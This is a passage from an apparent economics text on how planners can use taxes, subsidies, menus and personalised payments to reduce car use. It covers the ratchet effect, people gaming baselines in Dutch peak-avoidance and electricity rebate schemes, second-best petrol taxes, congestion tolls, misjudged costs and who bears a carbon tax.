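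Households do not always choose what is best for society, because they ignore the 291 yen it costs to include them. Ida and colleagues therefore used household traits to decide who should get a choice. In their 2023 revision, the best rule excluded 24% of households, enrolled 31% automatically and let 45% choose. Among those with a choice, each household that joined produced a gain of 2,033 yen, while each that declined would have caused a loss of 818 yen if enrolled. Each excluded household that wanted to join would have caused a loss of 2,012 yen, and each automatically enrolled household that would have declined produced a gain of 1,124 yen.

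These differences are probably overstated, like the 2023 estimate for targeting by traits alone. But after the stricter correction, the combined rule still gained more than two and a half times as much as either traits or free choice alone. So traits and self-selection can work better together, with the planner using traits to decide whose choices to trust.

### How much of the gap remains

A menu would add little for the simulated commuters in the Rhône because they face a yes-or-no choice. An auction that pays every winner the same rate per tonne would achieve roughly the same result as a uniform subsidy, cutting about 12.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide for €1,800 a day. That closes about 62% of the gap between guessing (3.8 tonnes) and full knowledge (17.9 tonnes), and overpayment accounts for the other 38%.

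The walking experiment suggests that menus can do better for choices of degree, but they have to be simple enough for people to use. Dizon-Ross and Zucker cite two other trials in which offering a choice of incentive schemes made results worse, one of which included a complicated reward for meditating three days in a row. In their own experiment, people advised on which target to choose walked 334 fewer steps than those who were not, though this difference could be due to chance.

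Auctions also take up people's time. Five minutes spent on a bid is worth about 76 cents at the €9.17 an hour used for travel time in the Rhône study. That is more than the average switching cost of 52 cents a day among commuters worth paying to switch. If all 221,571 commuters bid once a year, their time would be worth about €169,000, nearly half the €360,000 the planner would spend on payments over 200 working days. A planner could avoid most of this bidding time by announcing a rate per tonne and adjusting it until the budget is used up.

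## Learning from past choices, and how people can exploit it

A planner that deals with the same people every day can learn about them without asking any questions. It makes an offer, sees whether the person accepts, then updates its estimate of that person's switching cost and adjusts the next offer. Someone who takes the bus for €2 has a switching cost of at most €2, and someone who refuses has a higher one. After a few weeks of offers, the planner could know each commuter's cost precisely enough to remove most of the overpayment.

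This works only if people ignore the effect of today's choice on tomorrow's offer. Suppose the planner offers all five commuters €2 on Monday. From Tuesday onwards, it offers €1 to anyone who accepted and €3 to anyone who refused. If A accepts, A gains €1 on Monday and nothing afterwards. By refusing, A gives up that €1 but gains €2 on every later day. B breaks even on Monday either way and gains €1 a day afterwards by refusing. So A and B refuse, as do C, D and E, and the planner learns nothing. From Tuesday it pays A, B and C a total of €9 a day. If raising a euro costs society an extra 30 cents, the net gain is €3.30 a day, compared with €3.80 from a permanent offer of €2.

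### The ratchet effect

Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes planners who use a firm's current performance to set its future targets. A manager who does well today earns a reward but faces a harder target tomorrow. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) explains that firms therefore produce less than they could.

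Freixas and colleagues assume that the planner cannot commit to a rule for revising the scheme. If it could credibly promise to keep the offer at €2, A would accept on Monday. But once A has accepted, the planner has a reason to break the promise, because it now knows that A would switch for less.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove a strong version of this result for two periods. If the planner cannot commit to second-period payments in advance, no first-period scheme gets every type of person to reveal their cost. If one did, the planner would pay everyone only their cost in the second period. People would then gain by copying someone with a slightly higher cost, because they would lose less in the first period than they gained in the second. A menu that works once can therefore fail if the planner repeats it and uses people's earlier choices against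 them.

### Pretending through behaviour

Araldo and colleagues' planner learns about people only from their choices, so a keen cyclist who wants the payment meant for drivers has to avoid cycling. They consider it too pessimistic to assume, as many models of manipulation do, that people can report a false type and the planner will believe them.

The planner deals with one traveller over many trips and offers a payment y for the least harmful alternative. Let a be the value of that alternative to the traveller and b the combined value of the others. In the logit model, the chance that the traveller chooses the least harmful alternative is

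p(y) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a − b + y)/θ)]

Choices become more random as θ increases. Travellers fall into a few profiles, each with its own a and b. The planner knows the profiles but not which one a traveller has. Before each trip, it finds the profile that makes the traveller's past choices most likely and offers the payment announced for that profile.

The planner sets each payment to minimise expected harm plus β times expected spending. If h is the harm avoided when the traveller switches, the best payment satisfies

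h/β − y = θ/(1 − p(y))

The right-hand side is the logit form of the ratio F/f from the formula for the best single offer. If it exceeds the left-hand side when the payment is zero, the planner pays nothing. This happens with people who often cycle unpaid, so they have the most to gain from looking reluctant to cycle.

Araldo and colleagues split the advantage of pretending into a gain and a cost. The gain comes from receiving higher offers more often. The cost comes from making choices that suit somebody else. If the traveller would honestly choose the bike with probability p₀ but imitates a profile that chooses it with probability pᵣ, the cost at an offer of y is

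(p₀(y) − pᵣ(y)) × (a₀ − b₀ + y)

where a₀ and b₀ are the traveller's true values.

The gain has an upper limit. Let R be the difference in value, to the pretender, between the highest and the lowest payment. Let D be the most that a single choice can reveal about which of the two profiles the traveller is following, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On trip t,

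gain ≤ R × √(D(t − 1)/2)

The information in past choices grows at most in proportion to their number, and the pretender's influence on the planner's estimate grows at most with the square root of that information. On the first trip there are no past choices, so the gain is zero. If C is the lowest possible cost of pretending, it cannot pay on any trip for which

t < 1 + (2/D)(C/R)²

### Cyclists in London

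To test the idea, Araldo and colleagues fitted three profiles to London travel surveys from 2012 to 2015. In this test, the planner pays people to cycle. The average trip is 5.4 kilometres.

| Profile | Trips cycled without payment | Harm avoided by cycling (£) | Payment (£) | Trips cycled with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 52.4% | 2.88 | 0 | 52.4% |
| Public transport user | 4.0% | 2.22 | 0.15 | 4.1% |
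| Driver | 3.8% | 2.67 | 0.91 | 4.8% |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main text rounds the payments to £0.1 and £0.9, and for the last two profiles it prints the difference a − b where b should be.)

The researchers then simulated a cyclist who pretends to have one of the other profiles for 18 trips, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| How the planner learns the profile | Pretended profile | Gain (£) | Cost (£) | Net advantage (£) |
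|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes what the traveller reports | Public transport user | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Believes what the traveller reports | Driver | 10.04 | 0 | 10.04 |
| Infers it from choices | Public transport user | 0.36 | 3.34 | −2.99 |
| Infers it from choices | Driver | 0.49 | 3.36 | −2.87 |

When the planner learns from choices, pretending to be a driver costs a traveller at least about seven times what it earns her. The planner pays only for trips by bike, and to pass as a driver she must cycle on fewer than one trip in twenty, so an offer of 91 pence is worth only about 4 pence a trip. She also gives up cycling on about half of all her trips, each worth 36 pence more to her by bike than by the alternative, and so loses at least 17 pence per trip made.

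With these figures, the formula guarantees that pretending is not worthwhile for about the first 25 trips. In fact it is never worthwhile, because even completely fooling the planner from the start could add less than 5 pence a trip to the pretender's gain, well below the cost of pretending.

### What the result depends on

Araldo and colleagues assume that a pretender imitates one profile consistently and does not plan ahead. A cyclist who does plan ahead can beat their rule. She leaves the bike at home on the first trip, and the planner, having seen only that choice, takes her for a driver and offers 91 pence for the second trip. She then cycles and collects the money, having given up 36 pence to earn 91. The planner now recognises her as a cyclist, so she earns little in total, but the example shows that pretending does not always cost more than it earns.

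The payments are also small. Araldo and colleagues chose β so that the driver's payment would match a Norwegian experiment that paid 2 kroner per kilometre cycled. With the resulting value of 0.56, the planner treats £1 of spending as equivalent to 56 pence of harm. If the planner weighted spending and harm equally, the formula would set all three payments to zero. If the driver's payment were above roughly £2.40 a trip and nothing else changed, people would eventually gain by imitating a driver.

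Another assumption has the opposite effect. Araldo and colleagues assume that a traveller discovers the random part of a trip's value only after choosing. If she knows beforehand that it will rain or that she has an errand to run, choosing honestly is worth more to her, because she can cycle on the days that suit her best. On the same figures, imitating a driver would then cost her more than £2 a trip before any payment, instead of 17 pence.

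The limit on what a person can gain by pretending shrinks when D is small, which supports the surprising claim that a planner who finds it hard to tell people apart is harder to manipulate. But a planner who cannot tell people apart also cannot personalise payments accurately. In the extreme case, it offers everyone the same sum, so nobody gains by pretending.

The London profiles come close to this. Public transport users and drivers cycle almost equally rarely, and the planner records only whether a person cycles, a restriction that Araldo and colleagues defend on privacy grounds. The planner would need thousands of trips per person to tell the two groups apart. Yet the payment for drivers is six times the payment for public transport users, almost entirely because drivers cause more harm when they don't cycle. If the harm were the same, the payments would differ by about a penny. A planner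 that also recorded how else people travelled could pay the right group, but people might then find it easier to pretend to be drivers.

### Inflating the baseline

Many schemes pay people for improving on a baseline, a measure of their own past behaviour, without estimating their preferences. People can raise their payment by behaving worse while the planner measures the baseline.

Greentech Media's *Peak-Time Rebates* gives the example of an electricity customer who pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and, on certain hot days, also earns 60 cents for each kilowatt-hour below her baseline. On those days, each kilowatt-hour she saves is worth 80 cents, but only once she is below the baseline. Using more on an ordinary day raises her baseline and so increases her later rebates.

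Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, work out when this pays. If the baseline is the average of the last N ordinary days, an extra kilowatt-hour today raises it by 1/N. Let M be the expected number of rebate days whose baseline includes today, and r the rebate. The extra kilowatt-hour then earns

M × r / N

When rebate days are rare and unpredictable, using an extra kilowatt-hour on an ordinary day is worth roughly the chance of a rebate day times the rebate. Ellman and Xiao model a programme like one in New York that pays $3 per kilowatt-hour on about three days in a season of 150, which makes the extra kilowatt-hour worth about 6 cents. Running appliances for no reason costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it isn't worthwhile, but shifting consumption with a battery is, because it wastes only 2 cents of electricity.

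| Customer in the simulation | Real saving (kWh) | Apparent saving (kWh) | Payment per kWh really saved ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot inflate the baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.00 |
| Can inflate it | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.50 |
| Can also predict likely rebate days | 6.0 | 10.1 | 5.10 |

These figures are calculations of what a customer could gain, not observations of behaviour, but Ellman and Xiao also cite a field trial and legal settlements as evidence that real customers inflate their baselines. Preventing this inflation can reduce the real saving. In a variant where consumption varies from day to day, it costs more to shift consumption, and customers pay no penalty for exceeding the baseline, inflation disappears but the real saving falls to 2.9 kilowatt-hours.

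### Paying drivers to avoid the rush hour

The Netherlands has tried rewarding drivers against a baseline, in schemes called Spitsmijden ("avoiding the peak"). In the first trial, on the A12 motorway between Zoetermeer and The Hague, drivers could earn €3 to €7 for avoiding the road between 7.30 and 9.30 in the morning. *Give or Take?* (Rouwendal, Verhoef and Knockaert, 2010) reports that participants roughly halved their peak trips, and that about four fifths of the trips they changed moved to another time of day. Nearly 30,000 drivers had joined later schemes by 2011, when a Dutch government evaluation, *Resultaten mobiliteitsprojecten*, put the average reward at about €4 per avoided trip.

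These schemes usually measured the baseline before the rewards began. In Utrecht, cameras recorded number plates over 16 weeks in 2009, and the organisers invited people who drove in the morning peak at least three times a fortnight. From the end of November, participants earned €4 for each peak trip below their recorded level. If drivers had known this in advance, making one extra peak trip a week during those 16 weeks would have earned them up to €4 a week for the 17 weeks of the scheme, or about €4 per extra trip. Drivers who hadn't yet heard of the scheme had no reason to make such trips.

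A baseline measured before the scheme becomes less accurate as people change jobs or move house, and some then earn rewards for cutting trips they would have stopped making anyway. If the planner updates the baseline, drivers who cut their trips earn smaller rewards in future, so the ratchet effect returns.

Drivers could also cheat more directly. *Introducing Spitsmijden*, an overview from the consultancy McCormick Rankin Cagney, points out that the reward follows one registered car, so a household with two can drive the other one in the peak. In Rotterdam, the organisers removed 949 of 12,638 participants (7.5%) after checking their number plates and how many cars they had, the infrastructure minister told the Tweede Kamer (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015). The minister later said that organisers had removed about 3,600 of the 82,000 participants in all the schemes, or 4.4% (*Aanhangsel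 van de Handelingen*, 2016). The organisers did not pay the people they removed.

Neither percentage is a fraud rate. Some of the people removed may have forgotten to declare a second car, and the minister did not know how many had given false information on purpose. The checks may also have missed some people who cheated. The 2011 evaluation had found that almost all participants were acting in good faith. Even so, a member of parliament proposed fines for deliberate manipulation in *Motie van het lid Visser* (2016).

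### Driving in order to be paid to stop

A baseline also gives people who cause no harm a reason to start. Suppose another commuter, G, prefers the bus to the car by €1 a day, and the planner pays €4 a day to anyone who gives up driving after two weeks of regular car commuting. G drives for ten working days, which costs G €10 and other people €40. G then returns to the bus and recovers more than the €10 after three payments, while the planner keeps paying for bus trips that G would have made anyway.

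People sometimes change their behaviour to qualify for public money. Araldo and colleagues cite a study in which some people worked less to receive a subsidy for the under-employed. The Dutch evidence does not show that anyone took up peak driving for the reward. The Utrecht scheme left little opportunity for this, since the organisers selected drivers from camera records made before it started. A permanent scheme cannot keep relying only on such records, because it eventually has to admit people who have moved or changed jobs.

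Rewards can attract drivers even if nobody tries to cheat. Rouwendal and colleagues study a bottleneck where a queue forms because many people want to arrive at the same time. A toll that is highest at the most popular time spreads out arrivals and removes the queue. If the number of drivers is fixed, a reward that is zero at the most popular time and rises for earlier and later arrivals works equally well, because only the differences in payment between arrival times affect when people travel.

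The reward works less well if the number of drivers depends on the cost of driving, because it lowers that cost overall and so more people drive. In one version of the model, some drivers receive rewards for travelling outside the peak, and the shorter queue attracts others into it. When the number of drivers is fixed, it is best for everyone to take part in the scheme. The more sensitive drivers are to cost, the smaller the best share of participants, and in the limit it falls to zero. This result is theoretical, but it supports the consultancy's advice to use rewards mainly for temporary problems such as roadworks, when new drivers have less time to respond.

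### Why the tax is harder to exploit

A uniform tax depends only on the harm a person causes now. If A drives today to seem reluctant to stop, A pays €4 and faces the same tax tomorrow. G would pay €40 for ten days of driving and receive nothing for stopping. A driver with a second car the planner doesn't know about can make money from a reward scheme, whereas a toll camera charges both cars at the same rate. Drivers can still evade a toll with false number plates, but they cannot lower their future bill by causing more harm today.

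The planner may need to adjust the tax rate repeatedly to reach a target, and a large polluter could try to influence the next rate by resisting the current one. A single commuter among thousands has almost no effect on the rate, but does affect a payment that the planner calculates for that commuter alone.

The tax loses this advantage if the planner gives larger free allowances to people who have recently driven more. Each extra drive costs €4 today but may bring a larger allowance later, so people again have a reason to drive more while the planner is measuring their driving.

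## Where a uniform tax misses its aim

A tax of €4 per drive sorts the five commuters correctly because every drive does €4 of harm and every commuter compares the €4 with their true switching cost. In practice, old cars pollute far more than new ones, money matters more to some people than to others, and some people misjudge how bad the bus is. Personalised payments can correct for some of these differences, but only if the planner knows more than each person's switching cost.

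### Harm that the planner cannot measure

Suppose the average drive still causes €4 of harm, but D's old diesel causes €8, E's car €3 and C's new car €1. A, B and D should now take the bus, for a net gain of €7 a day. A tax of €4 per drive moves A, B and C to the bus and gains only €3. With a single charge per drive, the planner can gain at most €5, either by charging €2, which moves A and B, or by charging €6, which moves everyone except E.

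A tax in proportion to harm would gain the full €7, because C would pay only €1 to drive and D would pay €8. The planner can count drives or litres of petrol but often cannot measure the harm. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, wrote that nobody could yet measure an individual car's emissions reliably enough to tax them.

A planner in this position needs the best single charge on the thing it can count. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that this charge is an average of people's harms, weighted by how strongly each person responds to the price. Let h be the harm per unit that a person consumes, and b the number of units that the person gives up for each extra euro of tax. The best tax is

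t = Σ bᵢhᵢ / Σ bᵢ

If the planner raises the tax slightly, person i gives up bᵢ units per euro of increase. Each of those units would have done hᵢ of harm to other people, but it was worth t more to person i than its pre-tax price. The planner should therefore raise the tax until the sum of bᵢ(hᵢ − t) over everyone is zero.

Suppose one driver has a clean car that does €2 of harm per trip, and makes three fewer trips for each extra euro of tax. Another has a dirty car that does €10 of harm per trip, and makes only one fewer trip. The best uniform tax weights each driver's harm by how much they respond to the tax, so it is (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/4 = €4, although the average harm is €6. If demand is linear and a driver makes b fewer trips for each extra euro, a tax that differs from that driver's harm per trip by d euros leads to bd trips too many or too few. The average loss on each of these trips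 is d/2, so the loss for that driver is bd²/2.

| Tax per trip | Loss from the clean car (€) | Loss from the dirty car (€) | Total loss (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| €6, the average harm | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| €4, Diamond's rule | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| €2 and €10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tax of €6 does worse than the tax of €4 because it puts the clean driver off many trips that were worth making. If the two drivers' responsiveness were swapped, so that the dirty driver responded more, the best tax would be €8.

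### How much a petrol tax leaves undone

Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, studied local air pollution from California's cars and found that the best uniform petrol tax removes less than a third of the loss that an ideal tax on each car would remove. Their working paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (2013), uses about 120 million records from the state's emissions inspections, which show each car's mileage and its emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. When the price of petrol rose by 10%, owners of the quarter of cars with the highest nitrogen oxide emissions drove about 3% less, while owners of the cleanest quarter hardly changed their mileage.

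Dirty cars therefore get extra weight in Diamond's formula, and the best uniform tax is about 50% higher than the average harm. This correction helps surprisingly little. The 2013 figures below are averages over 1998 to 2008.

| How the petrol tax varies | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|
| One rate, equal to the average harm | 72.8% |
| One rate, set by Diamond's rule | 69.8% |
| A rate for each county | 65.3% |
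| A rate for each age of car | 34.0% |
| A rate for each county and age of car | 27.4% |

(All but the first row use Diamond's weights.) A single rate does badly because a small number of cars are extremely dirty. They pull the average up so far that a tax equal to the average harm overcharges more than 72% of cars, while it still charges the worst ones much too little. If the logarithm of the harm per gallon follows a bell curve with variance σ², the best single tax leaves a share of the loss equal to

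1 − e^(−σ²)

so the result depends only on how widely harm varies. In California σ² averaged 1.47, which implies that 77% of the loss remains, not far from the 70% in the simulation.

Fullerton and West were more optimistic, finding that a petrol tax alone achieves 62% of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, and that adding taxes on engine size and vehicle age raises this to 71%. But they had data on only 1,261 cars from a national survey, and estimated each car's emissions from those of a similar car tested in California. Cars of the same model and year can differ a good deal in emissions, so this matching probably hides some of the variation. Knittel and Sandler used each car's own test results, so their lower figure seems more reliable, at least for California.

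Carbon dioxide doesn't cause this problem, because a car emits it almost exactly in proportion to the petrol it burns. The carbon tax in the Rhône simulation is therefore well aimed if carbon dioxide is the only harm the planner cares about. If the planner also cares about smog, how well the tax works depends on the relative size of the two harms. In Knittel and Sandler's calculations, the petrol tax removes most of the combined loss only once the harm strictly proportional to petrol exceeds about 20 cents a gallon.

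The table also shows that a tax that varies with a car's age removes about two thirds of the loss. The planner can find the age on the car's registration papers and doesn't need to know anything about the owner's preferences. Knittel and Sandler suggest that the state could collect such a tax at each inspection, based on the miles driven since the last one. Taxing measured emissions would be more exact, but some owners already tamper with their exhaust controls between tests or pass by fraud, and this tax would give them another reason to do so.

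Personalised payments don't solve the problem, because the planner has to know the harm to decide whom to pay. Suppose it knew all five switching costs but believed that every drive did €4 of harm. It would pay A, B and C and gain €3, the same as the tax on drives. If it also knew the harms, it would pay A, B and D and gain €7, but a tax proportional to harm would achieve this without the planner needing to know the switching costs.

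A planner could instead pay people to scrap the dirtiest cars. With the worst 1% off the road, a uniform petrol tax would remove 38% of the loss, up from 30%. However, Knittel and Sandler cite earlier work by Sandler that found such schemes are not a cost-effective way to cut these emissions and may greatly overpay.

### Not knowing who does the harm

Diamond's rule requires the planner to know how harm varies with responsiveness, and few planners have millions of inspection records from which to estimate this. The planner in Kang's model lacks this knowledge and prepares for the worst case, so it prefers a ceiling on each person's use to a uniform tax, even though it could choose any price schedule.

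Suppose half of all drivers drive two days a week and the other half five, and the average driver causes €4 of harm per drive. If all drivers cause the same harm per drive, one light and one heavy driver together cause €28 of harm a week. In the worst case, the light drivers cause none and the heavy drivers cause €8 per drive, so the pair causes €40. Now suppose a tax persuades both to give up one day. This avoids €8 of harm, all of it from the heavy driver. A ceiling of four days a week avoids the same €8 without affecting the light driver.

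Kang proves that this reasoning holds in general. Under any price schedule, the worst-case harm per person equals the average harm per unit multiplied by the heaviest user's consumption. Only lowering that maximum consumption reduces the worst-case harm, so the planner gains nothing by interfering with consumption below the ceiling.

The planner may know that keener drivers tend to do less harm per drive, perhaps because they buy newer cars. The worst remaining possibility is then that every drive does €4 of harm, so the uniform tax is best again.

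For goods that benefit other people, the condition is reversed, and a uniform subsidy is best if the keenest consumers bring the largest benefits per unit. Electric cars may fit, since people who drive the most want them most and also save the most emissions. Kang's contrasting example is Covid-19 vaccination. The people most eager for it may already have been avoiding crowds, in which case vaccinating them protected others less. A cautious planner who fears this should require vaccination if the average benefit to others exceeds the average loss from forcing people who don't want it, and otherwise leave people alone.

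By the same logic, a planner who knows only that the five commuters' drives do €4 of harm on average does nothing. In the worst case, E's car does all €20 of the harm. The €4 tax would then stop A, B and C from driving, at a cost of €6, without avoiding any harm. Only a ban on driving would stop E, and it would cost the commuters €22 to avoid €20 of harm. By doing nothing, the planner gives up the €6 that the tax would gain if the drives were equally harmful.

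That seems too cautious. A planner who weighs the possibilities by how likely they are, and has no reason to connect harm with preference, would expect each drive to do €4 of harm and set the tax at €4. Kang's worst case also assumes that a few people might do almost unlimited harm. Kang finds that a planner who knows the largest and smallest benefit a unit can bring should pay a high rate for a person's first units and a lower one for the rest. For harm, the equivalent is a low tax on a person's first few drives and a higher tax on the others, which is much closer to an ordinary tax than to a ban. Still, harm can be very concentrated, as it is among the Californian cars. In the United States, 8% of drinkers consume about half of all the alcohol.

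Menus and auctions can't help here, because the harm a person does falls on others and has no effect on which option that person prefers. Two people with the same tastes will choose the same contract even if one has a car ten times as dirty. Kang shows that no scheme that offers everyone the same price schedule can use people's own reports to separate them by harm. An auction might reveal that D will take the bus for €6, but the planner would still have to inspect D's car to find out whether the switch is worth €6.

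### When driving depends on who else is driving

Diamond's weighted average also assumes that one person's driving does not affect how much other people want to drive. On a busy road it does, and the best tax can then be very different from that average. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of course notes on Diamond's article, gives an example in which two drivers harm each other but the best tax on driving is zero. The first driver responds only to the price, while the second also responds to traffic.

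With no tax, each unit of the first person's driving costs the second person 0.1, and each unit of the second person's driving costs the first ⅓. If a small tax makes the first person drive one unit less, the second gains 0.1. But the road is now emptier, so the second person drives 0.3 units more, even after allowing for the tax. This costs the first person 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1, which cancels the gain. To set the right tax, the planner would have to know how each person responds to traffic as well as to price.

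A simpler example isolates another difficulty, which is that people differ in how they weigh money against time. A fixed number of drivers can choose between two roads. The first takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, and the second always takes one hour. Without a toll, everyone takes the first road because it is never slower, so everyone spends an hour. The average time is

x² + (1 − x)

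which is lowest when half the drivers use each road. The average is then 0.75 hours.

A toll of x on the first road equals the delay each driver causes the others. Let s be the weight a driver gives to one unit of toll compared with an hour of travel. Drivers take the first road until x + sx equals 1, so its share of drivers is 1/(1 + s). If everyone weighs money and time equally, s is 1 and the toll produces the best outcome. If everyone gives money half as much weight as time, two thirds of drivers take the first road, and if everyone gives it twice as much, only one third do. In both cases the average time is about 0.78 hours.

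Differences among drivers matter less than all drivers differing from the planner's expectation in the same way. If half the drivers have s = ½ and half have s = 2, those with s = ½ take the first road, the rest take the other, and the average time is still 0.75 hours. The toll also works better because it falls as traffic falls. A fixed toll of ½ works just as well when s is 1, but if s is 2, everyone avoids the first road and the average time goes back up to an hour.

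### Tolls or subsidies for drivers who differ

The planner could also pay people to use the second road. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares subsidies with tolls when neither may exceed a given percentage of a road's travel time. If all drivers respond to money in the same, known way, the best subsidy always does at least as well as the best toll. If s varies and the planner knows only its range, a subsidy loses more of its effect than a toll that would work equally well if s were uniform and known.

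Their formulas for the best toll and the best subsidy give the following worst-case results for the two roads, in hours per driver.

| Cap, as a share of travel time | Toll, s = 1 | Subsidy, s = 1 | Toll, s between ½ and 2 | Subsidy, s between ½ and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 200% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Under the 50% cap, the subsidy does better when s is 1 because the cap allows the planner to halve a road's cost but not to double it. Multiplying the costs of both roads by the same number changes nobody's choice, so halving the cost of the second road has the same effect on choices as doubling the cost of the first.

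A toll and a subsidy with equal caps can affect the public budget differently. At the best outcome with s = 1, half the drivers pay ½ under the toll or receive ½ under the subsidy, so the toll raises as much as the subsidy costs. A planner who finds public money expensive to raise would still prefer the toll.

Tolls become more robust as they get larger. Suppose the planner charges 19x on the first road and 9 on the second. These tolls are so large that travel time hardly affects drivers' choices, so the value of s hardly affects them either. The average time is within 0.001 hours of the best whether all drivers have s = ½ or all have s = 2. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of networks, the planner can get as close to the best outcome as they like with tolls if the cap is high enough, but not with subsidies.

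This difference comes from the rules of the comparison. On these two roads, a planner could pay 19(1 − x) to drivers on the first road and 10 to those on the second. Drivers on either road would be 19 better off than under the large tolls, so everyone would choose the same road as before. Ferguson and colleagues rule this out by capping payments in proportion to travel time. The first road takes no time when it is empty, so the planner may not pay anyone to be the first to use it. Their result on subsidies also requires the planner to use the same payment rule for all roads with the same travel-time formula, in every network, so the planner can't add a constant to suit one network.

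They also assume that everyone has to travel. If people could stay at home, a toll of 9 would keep many of them there, and a payment of about 10 would attract people who had no other reason to travel. In practice, both the toll and the payment would have to be much smaller. The table is a better guide for moderate sums, and it shows tolls doing better only when the cap is above 50%.

A planner who knew each driver's s could charge that driver x/s, making the toll equally burdensome for everyone and cutting the average journey to 0.75 hours. With personalised payments, the planner also has to know what each person's switching cost will be after traffic has changed, because a payment based on today's switching cost would fail. When everyone is on the first road, both roads take an hour, so nobody's switching cost is above zero. Once half the drivers have moved, the first road takes only half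 an hour, and those on the second need a payment worth half an hour to stay there.

### When people misjudge their own interests

A tax relies on people to know what the bus would cost them. If everyone makes the same mistake, the planner can adjust for it. Suppose all five commuters overestimate their switching costs by €2. Under the €4 tax only A and B switch, but raising the tax to €6 moves C as well and keeps D and E in their cars. (Each drive again does €4 of harm.)

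The planner's task is harder if people make different mistakes. Suppose one commuter overestimates the switching cost by €6, another underestimates it by €2.50, and the others get it right. The planner knows this but doesn't know who makes which mistake.

| Who is mistaken | Who switches under a €4 tax | Net gain at €4 (€) | Net gain at €7 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A overestimates, D underestimates | B, C, D | 1 | 4 |
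| E overestimates, C underestimates | A, B, C | 6 | 4 |

The mistakes are the same in both rows, but the planner should charge €7 in the first and €4 in the second. The mistakes do no harm in the second row, because E should drive and C should take the bus whether or not they judge their costs correctly.

Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, argue that a planner who restricts people's options or steers their choices has to know how mistakes relate to preferences, not only how common mistakes are. This is because the loss from free choice is the chance that a person picks each option, multiplied by how much worse that option is than the person's best one, added up over all options and people. Their analysis leaves out taxes and harm to others.

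Manski and Sheshinski prove that when people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, requiring everyone to take the option that is best on average does at least as well as letting them choose. If some people choose correctly and the rest choose without regard to their preferences, free choice does better once the share choosing correctly is large enough, and that threshold depends on how much preferences differ. If everyone has the same preferences, the planner loses nothing by requiring the best option, but if preferences vary widely, a single requirement reduces welfare even when many people make mistakes.

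The harm a mistake does also depends on more than its size. In Manski and Sheshinski's example, a doctor who badly misjudges a patient's risk of disease does no harm if the correct figure would have led to the same treatment, but a small error matters if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold for treatment. They complain that behavioural economists have done much more to show that people make mistakes than to measure how much harm those mistakes do. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. But a person who cared only about the average number of survivors would have lost nothing by choosing either option. Similarly, a planner could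 not tell whether to change the tax from a survey showing that most drivers misjudge the bus.

Mistakes make personalised payments harder too, because people respond to the switching cost they expect. If A expects switching to the bus to cost €7 when it would really cost €1, the planner has to offer €7 to avoid €4 of harm. This is still worthwhile if A is mistaken, since the switch costs A only €1 and the rest of the payment is a transfer. If raising each euro of public money costs an extra 30 cents, the net gain is 90 cents. But if A's dislike of the bus is genuine, the switch loses €3 even before the cost of raising the money. The planner can't tell the two cases apart from past offers, because A accepts €7 and refuses €6 in both.

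People who ought to keep driving may now also accept an offer that is no larger than the harm. If D expects switching to the bus to cost €3.50 when it really costs €6, D will accept €4 and be €2 worse off. To prevent this, the planner would need to know what D will think of the bus after riding it, but can't learn that from D's past choices or answers until D has tried it.

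## Who bears the tax, and why compensation is hard

Under a tax of €4 per drive, A, B and C switch to the bus, which they like less than driving, and so lose €1, €2 and €3 a day. D and E keep driving and lose €4 each. Together the five lose €14, and the planner collects €8.

The planner can return the €8 as an equal refund of €1.60 each. Suppose the five commuters are also the people who suffer from the traffic, and they share the €12 of avoided harm equally, at €2.40 each. Everyone then receives €4. A ends up €3 ahead, B €2 and C €1, while D and E break even, so nobody loses.

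D and E break even for a general reason. When the tax equals the harm, the revenue equals the harm people still cause, so revenue plus avoided harm equals the total harm before the tax. Dividing that sum equally gives each person the average harm from before the tax. Someone who doesn't change their behaviour pays tax equal to the harm they caused before, so they lose if it was above average and gain if it was below.

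If E instead drives three times as far, causing €12 of harm a day, and still cannot switch, revenue rises to €16 and the refund to €3.20 each. The refund and the €2.40 of avoided harm are together worth €5.60 to each person. E pays €12 in tax and so loses €6.40 overall, while the other four gain between €1.60 and €4.60 each.

In the Rhône simulation by Javaudin and colleagues, many commuters are in E's position. About 86% pay the carbon tax, an average of roughly 60 cents a day, and 1.6% change how they travel. An equal refund would return 52 cents a day to each of the 221,571 commuters. The avoided carbon dioxide, valued at the tax rate, would add less than 2 cents each, even if the whole benefit stayed in the Rhône. A driver with a round trip of about 14 kilometres would therefore break even. Someone who drives 36 kilometres would pay €1.40 in tax and lose about 86 cents a day overall,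 or €170 over 200 working days. Someone who already walks would gain 54 cents a day.

### People who cannot switch

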